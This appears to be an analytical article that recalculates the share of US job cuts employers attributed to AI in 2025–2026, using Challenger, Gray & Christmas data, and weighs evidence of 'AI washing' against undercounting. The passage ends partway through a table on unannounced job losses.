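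No source shows how Challenger classified the UPS cuts, but its October totals suggest cost-cutting. Warehousing had 47,878 cuts that month, up from 984 in September. Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters, had 46,710, after averaging about 3,500 a month from January to September. Both jumps suggest that Challenger counted more than 40,000 cuts at UPS. Cost-cutting, with 50,437 cuts, was the only stated reason with that many in October. AI had 31,039, so Challenger cannot have counted the UPS cuts under AI unless it split them among several reasons.

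Amazon's 14,000 corporate cuts are harder to interpret, because the company explained them in several ways. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff that with AI it would "need fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today". In the memo announcing the cuts on 28 October, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", CFO Dive reports, and wrote that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership". She argued that AI lets companies innovate faster, so Amazon needed a simpler structure to keep up, though a reader could easily conclude from the memo that AI was the reason for the cuts.

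Two days later, Jassy was asked about the cuts on an earnings call and said they were not about AI, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). Gizmodo's *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025* (2025) quotes him as saying that the decision was "not even really AI driven, not right now at least". Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years* reports that he attributed the cuts to culture and too many layers of management, and ruled out cost-cutting as well. A company spokesperson was slightly more cautious, telling CFO Dive that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of the cuts, which leaves open the possibility that it was the reason for some.

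In the BBC's *The AI job cuts are here*, Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the largest technology companies were at the forefront of AI-related cuts, but that Amazon might also be correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. After Amazon announced another 16,000 corporate cuts in January 2026, the Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* reported that most analysts thought the company was freeing up money for AI investment.

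Even employees could not be sure whether AI was the reason they lost their jobs. Carrier Management (2026) describes N. Lee Plumb, who was head of "AI enablement" for his team at Amazon and one of the top users of its AI coding tool. When he lost his job in January, he knew only that it was not for failing to go along with the company's AI plans.

Depending on which of these accounts is right, Amazon expected AI to do the work, needed money for AI, or was removing managers for reasons that had little to do with AI. More than one account could be right, since Amazon's reasons may have differed between teams.

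Challenger still had to choose a category, and no source shows which one it chose. Jassy's explanation would fit best under restructuring, but that row contains only 7,588 cuts for October, so Challenger cannot have put all 14,000 of Amazon's cuts there that month. It probably did not count them in November instead, because Washington, Amazon's home state, had only 911 cuts that month, compared with 40,108 in October. If UPS accounts for most of the cost-cutting row, the remainder is too small to include Amazon's cuts. The only other rows with at least 14,000 cuts in October were AI, market and economic conditions, and closings. The last two do not resemble the reasons that Galetti and Jassy gave.

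This makes AI the most likely category, if Challenger entered all 14,000 jobs under one reason. If that reason was AI, about a quarter of the AI-attributed cuts in 2025 came from a company whose chief executive had told investors that AI was not the reason.

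## How the one-in-twenty share is calculated

The AI share is the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI divided by the total number of job cuts, using figures published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. For 2025 it is 4.5% or 4.7%, depending on whether December is included. Other defensible choices about what to count give shares from 0.3% to 8.2%. The choice of period matters even more, because employers attributed almost no cuts to AI in the first half of 2025 but a fifth of the cuts in October.

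### Reproducing the 4.5%

For January to November 2025, the period in Oxford Economics' briefing, the calculation is:

54,694 ÷ 1,170,821 = 4.7%

For the whole of 2025 it is:

54,836 ÷ 1,206,374 = 4.5%

The share fell because December added 35,553 cuts to the total and only 142 to the AI count.

Oxford Economics therefore gave the eleven-month count, "nearly 55,000", alongside a percentage that matches the full year. Its briefing is dated 7 January 2026, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not release the full-year figures until the morning of 8 January. Oxford Economics has not published its calculation, so the reason for the mismatch is unknown.

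Oxford Economics may have estimated the full-year total itself. Dividing the eleven-month AI count by any total between about 1,202,000 and 1,229,000 gives 4.5% after rounding. Adding the December 2024 figure of 38,792 to the eleven-month total, as a stand-in for the missing month, gives 1,209,613, which is within that range. The firm may also have seen the full-year total early or made a mistake.

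The mismatch matters little because the two shares differ by only 0.13 percentage points before rounding. Shares of 4.7% and 4.5% are about one in 21 and one in 22, so "roughly one in twenty" is a fair description of both.

### Changing what goes into the division

Both the AI count and the total can be disputed. The results below use full-year figures for 2025, except in the last row, which compares the eleven-month AI count with Oxford Economics' estimate of all US job losses in the same months.

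| Version | AI count | Total | Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% | What share of all announced job cuts did employers blame on AI? |
| Without DOGE cuts | 54,836 | 912,621 | 6.0% | What share did they blame on AI outside the DOGE programme? |
| With "Technological Update (possibly AI)" | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% | What would the share be if all the "possibly AI" cuts were due to AI? |
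| With both changes | 75,055 | 912,621 | 8.2% | What would it be on that assumption, outside the DOGE programme? |
| Against all job losses | 54,694 | 16.5 to 19.8 million | about 0.3% | How large are AI-attributed cuts next to all US job losses? |

The case for leaving out DOGE cuts is that this one programme made up 24% of the 2025 total and has little bearing on how often companies blame AI. AI's share is 6.1% whether the calculation leaves out the entire government sector or leaves out DOGE cuts and the 20,976 cuts at organizations that lost federal funding.

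To explain why US employers were cutting jobs in 2025, the total should include the DOGE cuts, because they were its largest single part. Removing any large category raises the shares of the rest. Removing closings and market conditions as well as the DOGE cuts would raise AI's share to 11.7%, but there is no good reason to remove those two. The case for removing DOGE is stronger because it was a single programme that is unlikely to recur at the same size, so it distorts comparisons between years.

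The 6.2% figure comes from a post on Econbrowser (2026) by the economist Menzie Chinn, who added all 20,219 cuts in the "Technological Update (possibly AI)" category to the AI count. Chinn said the purpose was "to bias the case for AI-related loss", so the figure is deliberately high. If only half of those cuts were due to AI, the share would be 5.4%.

There is little evidence of what fraction of the cuts attributed to technological updates should be counted as AI-related. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) describes the category in three ways: as technological updates that "likely include" AI, as updates "including automation and possibly AI implementation", and in its table as "possibly AI". A reader could infer quite different proportions from these descriptions. AI's true share could also exceed 8.2%, since AI may have contributed to some of the cuts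 attributed to restructuring and cost-cutting.

Job cuts attributed to AI equal about 0.3% of all job losses. This figure is useful for judging scale, but it is a poor estimate of the share that AI caused, because most dismissals have no stated reason.

Leaving out the 21,918 cuts for which employers gave no reason barely matters, as it raises the standard share only to 4.6%.

Another way to measure how often employers blame AI is to count job-cut plans instead of jobs. Amazon's announcement of 14,000 cuts would then have the same weight as a plan to cut 50. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted nearly 450 plans in October 2025 but did not report how many cited AI, so outsiders cannot calculate this share, which could be well above or below 4.5%.

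### Changing the period

Most of the monthly AI counts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' releases. The March 2026 count comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the April count from CME Group (2026). For July and August 2025, and for February and September 2026, the count is the difference between two running totals. Subtracting should give the right counts, because Challenger does not appear to revise earlier months and the 2025 counts add up exactly to the annual figure.

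| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced job cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75 | 744,308 | 0.01% |
| July 2025 | 10,300 | 62,075 | 16.6% |
| August 2025 | 0 | 85,979 | 0% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
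| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

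October accounted for 57% of the AI-attributed job cuts in 2025. Without that month, AI's share of the year's cuts would be 2.3%. If Oxford Economics had written its briefing in October, using figures for January to September, it would have put the share at 1.8%, or about one in 54. A month later, with October's figures included, it would have put the share at 4.4%.

The annual figure also averages two very different halves of the year. AI's share of job cuts was close to zero from January to June, then 11.9% from July to December, more than double the one-in-twenty share for the full year. The share was not steady in the second half either, since August had no AI-attributed cuts and December had almost none.

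Some of the contrast between early and late 2025 comes from the categories and from DOGE. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of July Challenger had attributed 10,375 cuts to AI and 20,219 to technological updates. It attributed no more to technological updates that year. The DOGE cuts also came mostly in the early months, which inflated the total and pushed AI's share down. Adjusting for each of these makes the rise look much less sudden:

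| Version | January–July 2025 | August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed cuts only | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| With "possibly AI" cuts | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| With "possibly AI" cuts, without the government sector | 6.0% | 11.6% |

The share rose more than eightfold between the two periods on the standard calculation, but nearly doubled with both adjustments. The adjusted version probably understates the change, because it assumes that every "possibly AI" cut was due to AI. Still, a claim that employers suddenly began to blame AI in mid-2025 depends heavily on how Challenger labelled about 20,000 cuts.

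### How much depends on a few companies

The monthly share varies a lot, largely because a single layoff plan can contain more jobs than all the other AI-attributed cuts that month. Amazon's 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025 are the clearest case. Bloomberg Government's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025) reported that Amazon had blamed AI for them, although its chief executive had denied this. Challenger probably counted them under AI. If it did, moving them to restructuring would reduce the AI share for all of 2025 from 4.5% to 3.4%.

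UPS could have had a larger effect in the other direction. If it had blamed AI for 40,000 of its October cuts, which Challenger appears to have attributed to cost-cutting, the annual share would have been 7.9%. Depending on the wording of two announcements, the 2025 share could have been anywhere from 3.4% to 7.9%, so the difference between 4.5% and 4.7% is small by comparison.

Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas cannot have attributed all of them to AI, because it counted only 7,624 AI cuts that month. Andy Challenger said in the firm's January release that Amazon's cuts appeared to have more to do with over-hiring and layers of management than with AI. If the firm had attributed Amazon's cuts to AI, AI's share of that month's total would have been 22% instead of 7%.

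The same release describes planned job cuts at the chemical company Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. Chemical manufacturers announced 4,701 cuts in January, most of them at Dow. Challenger probably counted the Dow cuts under AI. If so, Dow alone may have accounted for more than half of the AI count that month, even though technology companies announced 22,291 cuts.

Procter & Gamble probably accounted for most of the job cuts attributed to AI in November 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), P&G named AI among the reasons for its product-supply cuts, and the insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Challenger seems to have counted about 15,600 cuts for P&G. If it filed all of them under AI, they made up about three-quarters of that month's AI count, and without them AI's share of November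 job cuts would have been 9% instead of 28%.

A large plan affects the share less over a longer period. Removing the same 15,600 cuts from the first eleven months of 2026 would lower the share for those months from 20.6% to 18.7%. The 2026 share also depends less on its biggest month than the 2025 share did. May accounted for 27% of the AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2026, but without it the share would still be 17.4%, compared with 2.3% for 2025 without October. So the higher level in 2026 is much better established than any single month's share.

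### From 2023 to late 2026

Challenger attributed 16,989 of the 1,483,035 job cuts in 2023 and 2024 to AI, or 1.1%. The first AI-attributed cuts seem to date from May 2023, so the total includes several months with none because the category had barely begun. Leaving out the first quarter of 2023 raises the share to 1.4%.

Even then, the monthly share could jump. CME Group (2024) reported 5,943 AI-attributed cuts in August 2024, or 7.8% of that month's total and 35% of all AI-attributed cuts in the two years. No upward trend followed for almost a year, and Challenger attributed only 75 cuts to AI in the first half of 2025.

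The increase in 2026 lasted longer. AI was the most common stated reason every month from March to July, and accounted for 31% of announced cuts over that period. May had the highest AI count since Challenger introduced the category, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). By the end of that month, employers had attributed more cuts to AI in 2026 than in all of 2025.

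Technology companies announced 38,242 of May's cuts, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026), the most for the sector since August 2024. The two months make a useful comparison:

| Month | Technology-sector cuts | AI-attributed cuts, all industries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 39,563 | 5,943 |
| May 2026 | 38,242 | 38,579 |

Technology companies cut about the same number of jobs in each month, so an increase in technology layoffs cannot explain why the AI count was more than six times as high in May 2026. Not all of the AI-attributed cuts were in technology, and eWeek notes that many financial technology firms also cited AI in May. Either employers' reasons for cutting jobs or their explanations of the cuts had changed.

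The share then fell from 33% in July to 6.5% in August, when restructuring became the leading reason, and to 2.9% in October. Andy Challenger called August to October "three quiet months" for AI. The share rose back to 28% in November, but economic conditions remained the most common reason, as they had been in September and October.

Because of these swings, the running total for the year is a better guide than any one month. The AI share of all cuts since the start of 2026 developed as follows:

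| Period in 2026 | AI share |
|---|---|
| January | 7.0% |
| January–March | 12.7% |
| January–May | 22.1% |
| January–July | 23.6% |
| January–October | 19.7% |
| January–November | 20.6% |

The last of these is the 2026 equivalent of the period in Oxford Economics' briefing. Human Resources Director gives the AI count as 142,393, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas gives the total as 692,510:

142,393 ÷ 692,510 = 20.6%

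This is about one in five. The matching figure for 2025 is 4.7%, so the share has risen 4.4-fold. The full-year share would fall to 19.6% if this December is like December 2025, or rise to 22.9% if it is like May 2026.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026) lists AI as the leading reason for job cuts in the year to the end of August, with 116,175 cuts against 105,335 for market and economic conditions. Market conditions may have overtaken AI since then. Employers blamed them for another 25,107 cuts in November, which would have put them ahead of AI if they also accounted for about 12,000 or more in September and October combined. That seems likely, because they were the leading reason in both months.

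The share looks much smaller over the whole period since 2023. By the end of November 2026, Challenger had attributed 214,218 cuts to AI, or 6.3% of the 3.4 million that employers had announced since the start of 2023, up from 3% in January. Two-thirds of all recorded AI-attributed cuts came in the first eleven months of 2026.

### Why the share rose in 2026

A share can rise because the count goes up or because the total goes down, and in 2026 both happened. From January to November, AI-attributed cuts were 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, while all announced cuts were 41% lower. The AI count was therefore 2.60 times its 2025 level and the total was 0.59 times its 2025 level:

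2.60 ÷ 0.59 = 4.4

Changing one number at a time shows how much each contributed:

- With the 2026 AI count and the 2025 total, the share would be 12.2%.
- With the 2025 AI count and the 2026 total, the share would be 7.9%.

The growth in AI-attributed cuts was the larger cause of the increase, but on its own it would have raised the share only from about one in 21 to one in eight. The share reached one in five because announced cuts not attributed to AI also fell by 51%, from 1,116,127 to 550,117.

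Much of that fall was unrelated to AI. Government cuts dropped from 308,091 to 23,794 after the DOGE programme's main reductions, accounting for 59% of the total fall. Retail and warehousing cuts each fell by about 71,000, and the 2025 warehousing figure had included the large UPS plan. Together, the declines in these three sectors equal 89% of the overall fall.

Leaving out government in both years gives a fairer comparison. If none of the AI-attributed cuts were in government, AI's share of the remaining cuts rose from 6.3% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21.3% in the same months of 2026, an increase to 3.4 times the earlier share instead of 4.4 times. Readers of the briefing who compare 4.5% with 21% might therefore overestimate how much more often employers outside government were blaming AI, although the increase is very large on either basis.

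The total number of announced cuts also affects comparisons between single months. Employers attributed 31,039 cuts to AI in October 2025, nearly three times as many as in July 2026, but the share was 20% in October and 33% in July because July had the fewest announced cuts in two years. Between June and July 2026, the AI count fell by 22% while the share rose from 31% to 33%.

The count is therefore a better guide than the share to how many jobs are involved. Oxford Economics' comparison with all job losses is not distorted when total announced cuts shrink. If US workers were still losing 1.5 to 1.8 million jobs a month in 2026, the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would equal 0.7% to 0.9% of all job losses from January to November, up from about 0.3% a year earlier.

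## The case that the figure is too high

Oxford Economics suspected some employers of AI washing, or blaming AI for cuts they made mainly for other reasons. If this was common, AI's real share of the 2025 cuts was well below 4.5%. Employers have a motive to do this, and many had little AI that could do the work of the people they dismissed. But no published study appears to have measured how many of the 54,836 cuts attributed to AI had other causes.

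### The argument

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Employers choose the reason they give for a job cut, and Challenger relies on what they say.
2. Investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or past over-hiring.
3. Some employers therefore name AI when they cut jobs for other reasons.

It is hard to dispute that employers choose the reason they give for job cuts. It is less certain that citing AI pleases investors, but executives have a motive to cite it as long as they believe it does, even if they are wrong.

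Oxford Economics does not estimate how many of the AI-attributed cuts were AI washing, and "some" would be accurate whether the share was 2% or 80%. If it was a quarter, AI's share of the 2025 cuts would be 3.4% instead of 4.5%. If it was half, AI's share would be 2.3%. Oxford Economics' main conclusion holds in either case, because 4.5% is already small.

### Why an employer would name AI

Wharton professor Peter Cappelli has pointed out that many companies say only that they expect AI to cover the work. He believes they say this because they think investors want to hear it. HP's chief executive, for instance, told investors in November 2025 that AI could allow the company to cut 6,000 jobs in the coming years.

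Cappelli sees a precedent in what he calls "phantom layoffs". As Lichtenberg reports, share prices used to rise when companies announced job cuts, so some companies announced cuts they never made. The gains stopped a few decades ago, when investors began to notice. In November 2026, Cappelli was still describing some AI announcements as spin, according to CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*.

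Martha Gimbel, executive director of the Budget Lab at Yale University, thinks chief executives are also trying to avoid blame for poor management. Naming AI spares them from telling investors that they have struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain government policy, Rogelberg reports.

Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. He thinks many of them announced cuts to "impress" investors. The article, republished in The Irish Times, adds that many of the layoffs were at software companies whose share prices had fallen heavily in 2026 because investors were worried about AI. Those companies had a particular reason to appear to be adopting AI.

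The payments company Block shows how hard it is to judge a single case. In February 2026 its co-founder Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs, about 40% of the workforce, and wrote that the business was strong but that new "intelligence tools" allowed smaller teams. Many former employees and others in the industry suspected AI washing, according to LeadDev. Block's share price rose sharply after the announcement, which fits the investor motive, but investors may equally have thought Dorsey was right. Challenger attributed only 4,680 cuts to AI that month, so Block may account for most of them.

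### The comparison with tariffs

Employers blamed AI for about 54,000 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, although trade policy was hurting some industries. Gimbel said most economists would find this implausible, according to *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* (Human Resources Director), which summarises a Guardian article. ChatGPT had been available for only three years, and she argued that workforces do not adjust to a new technology that fast. She also thought some companies were reluctant to blame tariffs because of the political consequences.

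The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Challenger records one reason for each cut, and a manufacturer whose costs had risen because of tariffs could easily cite economic conditions, cost-cutting or a closure instead. Employers gave those three reasons for about 526,000 cuts in 2025. The tariff count is therefore probably too low, but that does not make the AI count too high, because an employer that wants to avoid mentioning tariffs can give many reasons other than AI.

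Gimbel's point about timing is a good reply to claims that AI is replacing workers across the economy, but it is less persuasive against a count this small. AI-attributed cuts equalled about 0.3% of US job losses, and a few early adopters could account for them even if most employers had barely changed. Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks AI is often a convenient excuse for layoffs, but he called Salesforce's explanation for its cuts plausible because customer support is close to what current AI can do.

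### What happens to share prices

If investors reward companies for blaming AI, the effect should be visible in share prices. Four analyses have found no consistent reward:

- Goldman Sachs matched recent layoff announcements to earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Their shares still fell by an average of 2%, according to Fortune (2025).
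- The researcher Mark Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average return after the layoff announcements was close to zero.
- The Financial Times looked at a year of AI-related job cuts and found that share prices rose the next day in fewer than half of cases. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index.
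- CNBC followed 23 companies in the S&P 500 index that had linked layoffs to AI. According to Briefs, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price on 15 May 2026, by an average of about 25%.

The CNBC result is the weakest of these. Shares fell at 13 of the 23 companies, which is close to an even split, though TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) presented the result as a sign that investors had stopped believing in such cuts. The average fall of 25% leaves out the other ten companies. The Financial Times' comparison with the Nasdaq has a different problem, since software companies made many of the cuts and their shares were already doing badly.

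The analyses suggest that blaming AI does not reliably raise a share price. But Oxford Economics claimed that AI sounds better than weak demand. If a company's shares fell by 2% after it blamed AI, but would have fallen by 10% had it admitted that sales were weak, it still benefited from blaming AI. Testing the claim would require comparing companies in similar trouble that gave different reasons for their job cuts, and none of the reported results does this.

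Executives may also be wrong about what investors want. Ma says managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to increase a company's value, so they could have the motive even though the average return is close to zero.

### What managers admit

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers website Resume.org. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles, according to an article quoted in the forum post *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers found that 59% say they emphasize*.

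This shows that many managers are willing to slant their explanations, but it doesn't measure how common AI washing is. A manager can emphasise AI when it was a real but minor reason. The question also covered hiring freezes, which are not job cuts, and hiring managers do not usually write a company's public announcements. People Matters' *Six in 10 firms blame AI for layoffs, but survey shows otherwise* attributed the managers' answers to firms, which makes the result sound more like a measure of what companies announce.

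The 59% is also hard to reconcile with Challenger's figures. If most employers had publicly blamed AI for their cuts, AI's share of the 2025 total should have been far higher than 4.5%. Perhaps managers blame AI when talking to staff and customers, but companies leave it out of announcements. Challenger may also file a cut under another reason when an employer gives several reasons, including AI. Or the survey may overstate how common the practice is.

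### Whether the companies had working AI

In many cases, employers did not have AI that could do the work when they cut the jobs. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using, as Tom's Hardware reports.

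The research firm Forrester reached a similar view in January 2026, finding that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have "mature, vetted" applications ready to fill the roles (Ha 2026, *AI layoffs or ‘AI-washing’?*). JP Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, said replacing a person with AI could take 18 to 24 months in such cases, if it worked at all.

Another research firm, Gartner, surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, many of them whether or not they had adopted AI. Gartner's *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026) puts the share of 2025 layoffs directly tied to productivity gains from AI at less than 1%. Applied to Challenger's total, that would be fewer than about 12,000 jobs, or less than about 22% of the cuts attributed to AI. The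 comparison is rough because Gartner may have counted different layoffs.

Since March 2025, New York State's form for mass-layoff notices has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology. In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI.

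The National Law Review notes that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or companies were not reporting it. An employer that expected AI to take over the work later could also have left the box blank in good faith. The result still suggests that companies are much less willing to attribute layoffs to automation on an official form than in public statements. Amazon's blank box, however, is consistent with Andy Jassy's statement to investors that the company's October cuts were not about AI.

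### False reasons and mistaken ones

Most of this evidence shows that AI was not yet doing the work, which does not make the stated reason false.

Klarna, one of Oxford Economics' own examples, seems to have overestimated AI rather than used it as an excuse for job cuts. According to Marcel Lukas of the University of St Andrews, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had stopped hiring because AI could do most of the jobs people do. Siemiatkowski later planned to reverse some of the company's AI-linked cuts. This reading assumes that he believed what he said about AI.

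Suppose two companies each dismiss 1,000 support staff and blame AI. The first has lost customers and would have made the cuts anyway. That is AI washing, so its 1,000 cuts should not be in the AI count. The second expects a chatbot to do the staff's work, finds that it can't, and rehires 500 people a year later. Its staff did lose their jobs because of AI, so counting them makes the figure too high only as a measure of how much work AI has taken over.

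Mistakes of this kind may be common. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites Forrester as saying that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs. The regret suggests that they had expected AI to do the work. But Forrester also expects employers to rehire offshore or at lower wages, which is consistent with some of them having wanted cheaper staff all along.

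### The costs of blaming AI

Employers also have reasons not to exaggerate AI's role. The business news site Quartz warns that exaggerating it can damage employees' trust, and cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, its finance chief said the aim was to remove layers of management and did not mention AI.

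David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), said companies could also face serious consequences if regulators thought they had misled investors. He added that employees tend to know how much AI their employer uses, so a false claim may be easy to expose.

These risks probably deter specific lies more than vague optimism. Regulators can check a company's claim that its software already handles half of all customer calls, but not a statement like Visa's that AI will reshape its work. Cuts at a company that makes the vaguer statement can still end up in the AI count.

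Amazon does not fit well with the idea that companies blame AI for job cuts to please investors, because Jassy had an ideal opportunity to do this in front of investors and did not take it. If Challenger attributed the October cuts to AI anyway, the count may be too high for a reason other than AI washing.

A motive does not show how often people act on it. Most companies would benefit from overstating their profits, but nobody could work out from this how many do. The same is true of AI washing. The surveys make it likely that some of the 54,836 cuts had other main causes, but they do not support any particular percentage.

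### Whether AI washing explains the rise in 2026

AI washing alone is unlikely to explain why AI-attributed cuts rose from 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 142,393 in the same months of 2026. If the number of cuts really due to AI had stayed the same, AI washing would have to account for 87,699 of the 2026 cuts, or 62%, even if there was none in 2025. If half of the 2025 cuts were AI washing, it would have to account for 81% of the 2026 cuts.

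Companies' motive to blame AI would also need to have grown much stronger within a year. This may have happened at software companies after their share prices fell. But Goldman Sachs had found by December 2025 that investors were not rewarding layoffs attributed to automation, so other companies had, if anything, less reason to blame AI than before.

The steep fall in AI's share of announced cuts between July and October 2026 does not fit a general habit of blaming AI either.

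There is also evidence that companies were making real plans around AI. Ma and colleagues found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment, and that some companies cut staff first to free up money for that investment. Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026) reports that in a Duke University survey of 750 chief financial officers, released in March 2026, 44% of companies planned AI-related job cuts that year. Finance chiefs have little reason to impress investors in a survey, so their answers are better evidence of their intentions than a press release would be.

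The same survey suggests many of the cuts were premature. Its director, John Graham, said the productivity gains executives saw were more wish than fact, as Fortune (2026) reports. Much of the rise in 2026 could therefore come from employers who sincerely expected more from AI than it had yet delivered.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, said in October 2026 that its data did not show AI replacing workers en masse, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a fair objection to the more dramatic claims about AI and jobs, but the data can't show that employers' explanations were false. AI-attributed cuts equalled less than 1% of US job losses in 2026, so they would be hard to see in national data even if AI had caused all of them.

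## The case that the figure is too low

The AI count could also be too low. An employer may cut jobs because of AI but give a different reason, so that Challenger files the cuts under restructuring, cost-cutting or "Technological Update (possibly AI)". This mislabelling lowers AI's share of announced cuts. Other jobs disappear without any announcement and never enter the tally, which lowers the number of jobs known to have been lost to AI, but AI's share of all job losses could still be higher or lower than 4.5%.

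### Cuts filed under another reason

*Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May* (Constantz, 2024) reports that Andy Challenger called his firm's AI count "certainly undercounting" in February 2024, when it stood at just over 4,600. He said companies that mentioned AI got headlines for about a month and "would rather go under the radar most of the time". He thought AI was probably also eliminating jobs in cuts that employers didn't attribute to it or didn't announce.

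In 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company planned to pause hiring for work that AI might soon do. Johnny Taylor, head of the Society for Human Resource Management, said IBM "got beaten up pretty bad" for saying so, and that other companies had decided to shrink without announcing it.

In early 2024 Carol Tomé of UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, but a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Anyone classifying those cuts by stated reason would have had to choose between the two accounts.

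In mid-2025, when Challenger had counted only 75 job cuts attributed to AI so far that year, the firm wrote in its report that "many companies categorize related changes more broadly", according to IT Brew (2025). Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using the term "technological update" more often than they had over the past decade, and that some avoided tying layoffs to AI because they "don't want press on it".

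In 2026 he described much less reluctance. In April he told IT Brew that "more and more tech companies directly attribute" their job cuts to AI, including cuts in areas they were giving up to focus on AI. After the May figures he called AI "the leading reason companies give for cutting jobs", eWeek reports. In December he said AI "was back in a big way", according to Inland News Today. He did not repeat in any of these comments that the count was too low.

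Andy Challenger's firm reads these announcements every month, so he is a good source on how companies word them. But he gave no estimate of how many cuts were missing. His strongest statement concerned a count of 4,600, so it would be wrong to apply it unchanged to the nearly 55,000 cuts of 2025.

### How far relabelling could raise the share

If employers were mainly reluctant to name AI in early 2025, the second half of the year gives a rough estimate of the undercount. From July to December, employers attributed 12% of announced cuts outside the DOGE programme to AI. Applying that rate to the 457,629 such cuts from January to June would attribute about 55,000 of them to AI instead of 75, and would raise AI's share for the whole year to 9.1%.

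This estimate is generous. It assumes that AI was as common a cause of job cuts in January as in October. The 12% also probably includes Amazon's 14,000 cuts, which may not belong in the AI category.

The restructuring and cost-cutting categories, which together contained 215,003 cuts in 2025, leave more room for error. The table shows how AI's share of all announced cuts would change if some of them were really due to AI:

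| Restructuring and cost-cutting cuts moved to AI | AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 13.5% |
| All | 22.4% |

Reclassifying all of them as AI cuts would be absurd, since they probably include more than 40,000 cuts at UPS, which cited efficiency and cost. No published evidence shows which of the other rows is closest to the truth. A modest amount of mislabelling would make "one in twenty" wrong and could easily outweigh the effect of AI washing.

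Counting more cuts as AI-related would not change Oxford Economics' conclusion about scale. If every restructuring, cost-cutting and "possibly AI" cut were included, the AI total would be 290,058, or 1.3% to 1.6% of US job losses in a year, based on the firm's estimate of 1.5 to 1.8 million losses a month.

### Job losses that nobody announces

Announced cuts probably equal less than 6% to 7% of US layoffs, and some jobs go without a layoff at all. The main ways a job can disappear unannounced are:

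| What happens | In the Challenger tally? | In official layoffs and discharges? |
|---|---|---|
| A small employer dismisses someone | Rarely | Yes |
| A large employer dismisses people a few at a time | Rarely | Yes |
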